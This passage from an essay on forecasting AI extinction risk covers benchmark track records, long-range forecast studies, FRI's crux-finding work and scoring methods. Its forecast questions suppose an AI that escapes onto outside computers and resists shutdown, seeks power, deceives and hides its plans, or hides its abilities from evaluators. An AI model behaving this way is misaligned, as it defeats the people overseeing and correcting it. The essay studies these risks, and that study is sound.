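Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He says Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. If the pattern holds elsewhere, some forecasters who underestimated test scores may have been closer to the truth about useful work.

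### From capability to extinction

Suppose the fast forecasters are right about AI progress. It still takes several further steps to get from a very capable AI to human extinction. Let *C* mean that AI becomes capable enough to overpower humanity before some deadline, *L* that humans lose control of it, and *X* that everyone dies as a result. The risk through this route is

$$P(C)\times P(L\mid C)\times P(X\mid C,L),$$

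where the vertical bar means "given that". (People could also use AI to kill each other without losing control of it, which would need a separate chain.)

Suppose Ada and Ben, the invented forecasters, have these beliefs:

| | AI becomes capable enough | Humans lose control, if it does | Everyone dies, if they do | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Ben | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |

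Ada's risk is thirty times Ben's. Suppose AI does become that capable, well before Ben expected. Both replace the first number with 100%, which gives Ada a risk of 10% and Ben a risk of 1%. Ada was the better forecaster of AI progress, but they still differ by a factor of ten, entirely because they disagree about losing control. Among the 38 resolved XPT questions, the ones about AI were about its progress, so they bear only on *C*. None of the 38 tested whether people can control an AI more capable than they are, or what it would do if they couldn't.

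Real superforecasters behaved somewhat like Ben. Even when FRI asked them to assume AGI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of AI-caused extinction was still well below the AI specialists'.

Being wrong about capability can affect the rest of the chain, though. Ben may have underestimated AI because he doesn't understand how these systems work, and the same ignorance could explain his 2%. Fast progress also gives people less time to learn how to control the systems, which is one reason LEAP's experts gave higher risks in the rapid scenario. So the AI specialists' better record deserves some weight when judging their forecasts of danger.

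Accurate short-range forecasts of AI progress can't lend much weight to a long-range forecast of catastrophe, because the same record would equally support people who expect AI to become extremely capable and remain harmless. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies came closest on the speed of progress. Someone who trusted them for that reason would still have to choose between leaders who feared the result and leaders who didn't.

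Before people can lose control of a capable AI, they also have to give it something important to do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from deployment (actual use in organisations) and from the transformation of society. Forecasts of deployment have a mixed record. Most forecasters on Todd's list expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%, but the economy as a whole changed about as little as they had expected. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, and that this makes the lack of disruption harder to explain. A forecaster can evidently predict AI's capabilities correctly and still misjudge its effects on society.

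Even a forecast that covers only capability can fail because of one bad component. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with what developers would have. Her estimates centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her premises were impressively accurate, including her figures for spending on AI and the price of computation, but her date was about twenty years too late.

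The main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how quickly better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, but a later estimate was 200%. At that rate, efficiency triples each year instead of growing by a factor of 1.3, and the difference compounds to a factor of about 65 after five years. Researchers later found this mistake because they could measure algorithmic progress year by year. Nobody has comparable measurements for the chance that a superhuman AI escapes human control.

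### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

All the XPT questions scored so far came due within about three years, whereas the extinction forecasts run to 2100. Accuracy on the short questions helps in judging the long forecasts only if some of that skill carries over to questions that resolve decades later. Tetlock asked forecasters a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to the research for *Expert Political Judgment*. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

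The samples included only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, based on how they described their own work. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in borders.

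The researchers deliberately chose events that are uncommon but not extremely rare. After 25 years, the events in five of the 42 proliferation questions and nine of the 40 border questions had happened.

The table gives approximate Brier scores calculated from the researchers' fitted trend lines. For comparison, it includes the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave that percentage for every event.

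| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation: everyone else | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: known base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: all forecasters | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Borders: known base rate | – | – | 0.17 |

Everyone's errors grew with time. Some of that growth was unavoidable, because more of the events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes a low forecast less safe. The base-rate rows allow for this. At 25 years, the proliferation specialists were still much more accurate than the imaginary forecaster, who was given a base rate that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. On borders, the real forecasters were barely more accurate than the imaginary one, and the border specialists did no better than the non-specialists.

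When the proliferation specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, the country did not go nuclear 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. So the specialists did not do well just by predicting proliferation more often.

But the specialists' advantage depends heavily on a few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the first two did so in the same year. The main statistical test treats each combination of country, survey and time period as a separate case, 126 in all, even though ten-year and 25-year forecasts for Pakistan have largely the same outcome. Tetlock and colleagues also tested a hypothetical in which Iran had acquired the bomb, and the specialists' advantage increased slightly, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation but adds no real events.

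The two subjects may differ because a country needs reactors or enrichment plants before it can have a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Secession may depend more on politics that outsiders can follow just as well in the newspapers. Specialists have no past AI takeovers from which to learn the early signs.

### Adding up risk over time

Long-range forecasters also need to be consistent across time periods. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance over five years should give it 19% over ten and 41% over twenty-five, if the risk stays constant. Tetlock and colleagues used this compounding formula to calculate each person's expected longer-range forecasts from their five-year forecast. The actual forecasts differed from the compounded figures by 8 percentage points on average, and from the figures given by simple addition by 10 points.

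People were therefore closer to compounding than to adding, but those who began at 10% or more usually raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened. The average fit also looks better than it should because the answer form allowed only steps of ten percentage points. This led to 65% of answers being zero, and zero compounds to zero. Proliferation specialists seemed to follow the formula most closely, but expertise made no statistically significant difference.

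The 1997 group answered one question much nearer to existential risk. They estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average forecast of nuclear use | Proliferation specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Compounding the specialists' 25-year figure gives 37% for a century, close to their actual answer, although their 50-year figure was higher than compounding implies. Everyone else gave 18% for 25 years, which compounds to 55%, so their 42% for the century was too low to be consistent with their 25-year figure.

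Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores, but this is very slight evidence for their view. They gave 25 years without nuclear use an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%, which makes the Bayes factor about 1.09. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, because they had been more confident that it wouldn't happen. The specialists' better record also doesn't help readers choose between the forecasts for 2097, because the two groups practically agree on them.

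Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions, that the period turned out to be calm, and that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They still showed that experts can sometimes beat simple rules over 25 years, which some sceptics had called impossible. Whether this skill extends to events with no precedent remains unproven, and their results on borders suggest caution about assuming that it does.

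### The questions due in 2030

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The outcome depends on one man's opinion, but forecasters knew in 2022 that it would be Bostrom's. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

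Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These would test forecasts about AI deployment, although many things besides AI affect both numbers. Questions on hydrogen and carbon capture will come up again, which should help show whether the experts' optimism about climate technology was premature or wrong.

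Some outcomes won't show which group forecasts better. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so their forecasts will be about equally accurate whatever happens.

FRI also plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. More questions will make the accuracy scores less noisy, but the number of forecasters can't grow, so even with a perfect measure of skill, the test could easily miss a correlation much below 0.2.

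## Can opponents agree on earlier events that would change their minds?

FRI chose the XPT questions that resolve in 2030, and the forecasters never said how the answers would affect their views on extinction. A superforecaster who turns out to be wrong about the American software industry can therefore keep her estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. To prevent this, researchers can ask both sides in advance which events in the next few years would change their estimates for 2100, and by how much. Such events are called cruxes.

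### The arithmetic of a crux

People in this debate often call their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe their p(doom). Let *C* be an event that may happen before 2030. A consistent forecaster's p(doom) today is the average of what she would believe after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\text{doom}\mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{doom}\mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

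A forecaster's current p(doom) limits how far she can say a likely event would raise it. If her p(doom) is 1% and she gives the event a 50% chance, she can't say that it would raise her to 10%, because a 50% chance of a 10% risk is already 5%. An event can raise her from 1% to 10% only if she gives it a chance of 10% or less.

Suppose Ada's p(doom) is now 20% and Ben's is 1%. They consider whether spending on AI will keep growing until 2030 and whether, by then, an AI will copy itself onto outside computers and resist being shut down.

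| | Chance of the event | p(doom) if it happens | p(doom) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows: Ada | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Spending grows: Ben | 90% | 1.05% | 0.55% |
| An AI escapes: Ada | 10% | 56% | 16% |
| An AI escapes: Ben | 2% | 25.5% | 0.5% |

The spending event, which is likely, would raise Ada's estimate by one percentage point, and the escape, which is unlikely, would raise it by 36. Weighted by her own probabilities, her estimate would move up or down by an average of 1.8 points for spending and 7.2 for the escape. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues rank cruxes by expected revisions like these. They call an event a "red flag" if it would change minds greatly but is very unlikely.

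Some shocking events would not change a forecaster's p(doom), so they are not cruxes. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a forecaster called Eve gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her p(doom) is 3% whether or not the attack happens.

A crux can also change how far apart two people are. Ada and Ben start 19 points apart. If spending grows, the gap will be 19.95 points, and if it doesn't, 10.45. Both give growth a 90% chance, so both expect the gap to stay at 19 points. The expected gap stays the same for any event to which they give the same probability, as long as Ada remains the more worried one either way. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

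If Ada gives the event probability *a* and Ben gives it *b*, she expects the gap to shrink by

$$(a-b)\times\left[P_{\text{Ben}}(\text{doom}\mid C)-P_{\text{Ben}}(\text{doom}\mid \text{not } C)\right].$$

For the escape, this is 0.08 × 25, or 2 points. Ben's calculation uses Ada's revisions instead and gives 0.08 × 40, or 3.2 points. All of the expected convergence comes from the case where no AI escapes and Ada becomes less worried. If an AI escapes, the gap widens to 30.5 points, although the ratio of Ada's estimate to Ben's would fall from twenty to about two.

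### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI followed up the XPT with an adversarial collaboration to look for cruxes. In this kind of study, opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had written good explanations. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended most of them.

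The format addressed several complaints about the XPT. Participants worked on a single subject and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read essays recommended by the funder's staff and questioned specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what followed.

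The concerned group's median p(doom) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's fall. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. The two groups' forecasts nearly overlapped, since the most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

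Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would, in expectation, shrink the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

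The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for better results. It suggests that when people disagree this much, probably no single question will greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might reduce it more, but the institute didn't ask in this project how the events were related, so nobody can calculate their combined effect.

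The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. The sceptics said they would respond to a real demonstration of danger, but theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them. Economic growth and most milestones in AI capability were weak cruxes.

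Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted colleagues would suggest surprising new information. It is sensible to pay attention to peers for that reason, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, good evidence could take a long time to have any effect.

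People in other fields don't always change their minds in such projects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are self-reported, and some scholars may have overstated their open-mindedness.

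### The next thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But when FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

FRI also asked how likely AI was in the next thousand years to cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group's estimate was 1.3 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

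FRI lengthened the period and broadened the list of outcomes at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the agreement. The displacement dates suggest that timing matters a lot, although a commenter on FRI's announcement wondered whether "displace" covered people who willingly defer to AI advisers that serve them well. One of the sceptics wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high, and that the risk rose substantially over longer periods.

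If the sceptics mainly think the danger is distant, evidence that it is arriving sooner should worry them. But some also thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that humans would remain necessary for many uncommon tasks. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

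Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed partly because they had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

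No event before 2030 will settle which starting point is better. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a different exercise, in which one person assigns her own probabilities to the steps in another's chain of events. If Ben did this with Ada's chain, he could at least see which step they disagreed about most.

### Conditional trees

FRI also tried to find better questions through individual interviews with specialists. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would signal rising danger at several earlier dates, and said what their probability would be after each event.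 The result is a conditional tree, in which each event has one branch for yes and one for no.

Staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each. FRI used their answers, along with guesses about what experts would say, to choose a short list for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question, and 11 worried experts each answered a few questions. All eight superforecasters had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent.

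To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each one would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. Let *u* be her probability of extinction now, *u*₁ and *u*₀ her probabilities after a yes and a no, and *c* the chance of a yes. The share of uncertainty that the question removes is

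$$\frac{H(u)-c\,H(u_1)-(1-c)\,H(u_0)}{H(u)}.$$

An irrelevant question scores 0%, and one whose answer would reveal whether extinction will happen scores 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who puts the risk at 25%. She gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The question about that event scores about 5% for her. In the adversarial collaboration, at least half of each group had a question that scored 5% to 10% or better.

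The table gives average scores for some of the questions in the conditional trees study.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world responds badly | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
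| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and soon affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI exists that is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (a popular Metaculus question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored almost zero.

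FRI chose most of its questions to be informative, while the platforms' users chose theirs out of interest, so we would expect FRI's questions to score somewhat higher. A single answer can also change the averages a lot. One superforecaster gave the event in the second row a 0.5% chance and said it would raise his estimate from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25%. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5% instead of 3.55%, which is still higher than the average for any of the popular questions.

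The worried experts expected to learn very little from questions due soon. On average, they expected the answer to a question due by 2030 to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for a question due between 2040 and 2070.

Several bad events together could have more effect than one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of the first four events in the table. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. They said it would be about 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, or roughly 10%, which is fairly close to the experts' average of 17%. If none of the four happened, the superforecasters' estimate would fall to about a third of its starting value.

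Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the study's final question and four of its most informative indicators to the public. It also combined them into conditional pairs, so anyone can record in advance one forecast if the earlier event happens and another if it doesn't.

### When the answers come due

Most questions from the adversarial collaboration, and many from the interviews, have a 2030 deadline. Some could resolve "yes" years earlier, but they usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Early results will therefore lean towards "yes", which is the alarming answer on many of these questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again from 2030 onwards to see whether their new estimates match the ones they predicted.

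A question's wording may keep its answer from changing forecasts as predicted. One question asks whether an AI will behave deceptively, and the superforecasters said on average that a "yes" would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2. The question can resolve "yes" if an AI from a leading company causes $10,000 of damage and experts conclude that it was hiding its plans. It can also resolve "yes" if a leading company reports that one of its most advanced systems was deceptive, even if this did no harm. A forecaster who had the first case in mind could reasonably refuse to triple her estimate after the second.

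Other questions may never get an answer. The earliest, due in 2026, is whether AI is helping to develop AI or to expand its own capabilities. A "yes" requires two of three results. One is that more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI, and someone has to run that survey. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement criticized the earlier study for a different reason, saying that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others on the same list and would take a whole team of human engineers.

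### Evidence and causes

Like LEAP's scenario forecasts, the forecasts in these two studies are not estimates of what an event would cause. McCaslin and colleagues let their interviewees name any event that would be informative about the risk, even if it wouldn't affect the risk.

An event can be a sign of higher risk without causing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are in a reckless race. In a race, the chance of a serious accident before 2030 is 40% and the chance of doom by 2100 is 20%. Without a race, those chances are 10% and 2%. Suppose also that the accident itself has no effect on doom. The overall risk of doom is then 11%, but a forecaster who learns of an accident should raise her estimate to 16.4%, because the accident makes a race more likely. If there is no accident, she should lower it to 9.2%. A government that prevented the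 accident without stopping the race would leave the risk at 11%.

Now suppose an accident frightens governments into action that halves the risk. Her estimate after an accident should then be 8.2%, lower than if there had been none. Two people who agree completely about the dangers of a race may revise their estimates in opposite directions after an accident because they disagree about how governments would react. The first question in the table above avoids this ambiguity by counting the disaster only if the world also responds badly.

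The question about aligned AI shows how a conditional forecast can mislead policymakers. The superforecasters would on average lower their estimate of extinction risk by about a fifth if they learned that no AI was both highly capable and aligned by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome to mean that highly capable AI probably didn't exist at all. If so, the forecast doesn't imply that abandoning alignment research would reduce the risk.

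### Revisions that may never come

People may also fail to revise their forecasts as they said they would. Many forecasters in the conditional trees study first gave answers that broke the rules of probability and were asked to try again. McCaslin and colleagues know of little evidence on whether people are good at conditional forecasts.

Their own data give some reason for doubt. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change their estimates. The group had said that even if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI, the group's estimates would rise by a factor of only 2.4 on average. The news of those months may have changed the two forecasters' minds, or they may have thought harder about the scenarios.

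The catastrophe might also come without a warning. Suppose Ada puts the risk at 20% and thinks that half of all possible catastrophes would show a clear sign by 2030, with no false alarms. If 2030 passes without a sign, her estimate should fall to about 11%. If only one catastrophe in ten would give such a sign, it should fall to about 18%. If an AI could hide its abilities from METR's testers, one of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration would resolve to a reassuring "no", and a sceptic waiting for a demonstration would have no reason to change his mind before it was too late.

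## Can forecasters be scored against each other?

Organisers can score forecasters against each other within days, whereas a crux can take years to resolve, and the people who chose it may not change their minds even then. Organisers don't need to know the outcome, so they can ask about 2100 as easily as about next week. They can also score forecasts of human extinction, even though nobody would be left to check those forecasts if it happened.

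The XPT used a method of this kind called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, start with forecasters who have strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Team members research a question together, and each of them then predicts the median forecast of the other team. If *q* is her prediction and *m* is the other team's median, her prize shrinks in proportion to

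$$(q-m)^2.$$

Each forecaster expects the other team to be careful people who are trying to be right, so her best way to guess their answer should be to work out the right answer herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point here, meaning an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

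People could converge on an answer other than the truth. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The organiser pays them only if all three answers match.

If all three answer zero, they win, and none could gain by changing their answer alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Matching at 100 million or at 500 million is also an equilibrium. The organiser would like them to match at 500 million, but she can't simply reward that answer, because it is what she is trying to find out.

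Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one contestant does. The three can no longer all match by answering zero or 100 million, so Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too. This argument holds only if the prize is large enough to justify the effort and everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

That last assumption is hard to accept for extinction. The AI specialists and superforecasters in the XPT worked on the question for months, and their final estimates still differed by about a factor of eight. Even if everyone did reach the same answer, the prize would reward them for agreeing on 500 million when the true number was two billion.

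### Two tests

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They offered one group prizes for the best Brier-type scores and another prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group received prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

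The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better). The first measure uses only people's middle estimates, and the second also uses the ranges they gave.

| Group | People | Middle estimates | Full ranges | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
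| Brier-type scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring produced almost as much improvement as ordinary scoring, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40). On the second measure, it produced about two-thirds as much, and the difference was significant (*p* = 0.03). On questions like these, forecasts made under reciprocal scoring are therefore only slightly less accurate than those made under ordinary scoring, and clearly better than those made with no reward for accuracy.

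But these questions were easy for the method. Someone who thinks New York will reach 77 degrees has no reason to expect superforecasters to say 60, so predicting their answer is nearly the same task as predicting the temperature. The participants were also predicting the answers of a panel with a better record than their own, rather than those of another team of equals.

The second study used the two-team design for questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year, and how many it would kill if the government immediately adopted any one of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Ordinary conditional forecasts can't isolate a policy's effect, but reciprocal scoring lets organisers ask what would happen if a mask mandate started immediately and everything else stayed the same, even though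 no one will ever observe the result.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). They expected the most from a three-week stay-at-home order with a mask mandate and free masks, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last. Later analyses of real policies also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was much stricter than most American ones.

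Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, since both had read the same models and news. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but the country reported nearly 379,000. For all of 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors show how far a well-motivated group with excellent records can miss, though they don't prove that the policy ranking was wrong.

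### Believing 10% and reporting 1%

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. The table compares her penalty under reciprocal scoring with her expected Brier penalty if someone could score her forecast whether or not extinction happened.

| She reports | Reciprocal penalty | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.0900 |
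| 1% | 0 | 0.0981 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.1000 |

Reciprocal scoring removes the incentive to report zero, but it can still reward a forecaster for reporting something she doesn't believe. If she privately believes the risk is 10% but expects the others' median forecast to be 1%, she does best by reporting 1%. Her own belief affects her best answer only if it affects what she expects the others to report. If all her colleagues have the same belief and expectation, they will all report 1%, receive their prizes and appear to agree that the risk is 1%.

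Squared distance also does little to separate very small probabilities. If the other median is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both off by a factor of ten, but the penalty is 0.000081 for the first and 0.0081 for the second, a hundred times as large.

Karger and colleagues have a partial answer, because people also care about being right. In their model, a forecaster loses utility both for missing the truth, with weight *α*, and for missing the others' average, with weight *π*, which the organiser sets through the prize. Her best report is

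$$\frac{\alpha\times\text{her belief}+\pi\times\text{the average she expects}}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

With equal weights she reports 5.5%, and if the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, she reports 1.9%. This conflict doesn't arise in the model, because everyone receives unbiased information and knows of no reason why the others should see things differently. Each forecaster therefore expects the others' average to equal her own estimate. That expectation is plausible for a new question about a mask mandate, but anyone who works on existential risk already knows the other side's views.

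After the COVID-19 study, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. This is reassuring for that tournament, but we can't infer from it what people would do when their beliefs differ from the expected median by a factor of ten.

A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article. She would then score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but if each person's chance is 1%, it rises to about 60%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to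 move the team's median.

Karger and colleagues respond to the worry about bias by citing the forecasters' records, arguing that if the other team is known to be well calibrated, predicting that it will err is a poor strategy. But superforecasters earned those records on short-range questions, and two teams can make the same mistake. For example, the XPT superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. If that was their median, someone who had said 80% would have received a reciprocal penalty of 0.60, while someone who copied the group would have received none. Their Brier penalties would have been 0.04 and 0.95, respectively.

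Other problems have practical remedies. Organisers can discourage laziness by having outside judges rate people's written reasons, and they can make collusion harder by hiding who is on which team. They can also reward people for predicting the views of several groups separately, instead of a single consensus. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal to do this for four schools of thought on China. The XPT's paid questions about superforecasters and experts did something similar, and because participants gave their own probabilities separately, the worried forecaster could answer 10% on those questions without changing their own forecast.

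### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

A scoring method could instead reward the worried forecaster for an honest answer that she expects to be unpopular. Dražen Prelec published such a method, Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how others will answer (Atanasov and Himmelstein, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, 2023).

Let *x̄*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*, and let *ȳ*ₖ be the geometric average of the shares that people predicted for it. A respondent who gives answer *k* and predicts shares *y*ⱼ scores

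$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where *α* is now any positive weight. The first term is high when her answer is more common than people predicted. The second rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction is at least 5%, and 30% of people say yes. Those who say yes predict on average that 40% of people will say yes, and those who say no predict 15%. The method depends on this difference, which arises because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. The table gives the first term of the score for each answer.

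| | Share saying yes | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a worried person expects | 40% | +0.59 | −0.21 |
| What a sceptic expects | 15% | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| What happens | 30% | +0.40 | −0.09 |

The worried person expects to score better by saying yes, despite expecting to be in the minority, and the sceptic expects to score better by saying no, so both have a reason to answer honestly.

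Honest answers maximize a respondent's expected score only if there are many respondents and the others are honest too. Respondents must also start from the same background beliefs, so that their predictions differ only because each treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think. (Witkowski and Parkes later developed a version for small groups that doesn't require shared background beliefs.) Forecasters of existential risk have read many published surveys, which can remove the incentive to be honest. If everyone had learned from a survey that 30% would say yes, they would all predict 30%. "Yes" would then score ln(0.3/0.3) and "no" would score ln(0.7/0.7), which are both zero, so respondents would gain nothing by answering honestly.

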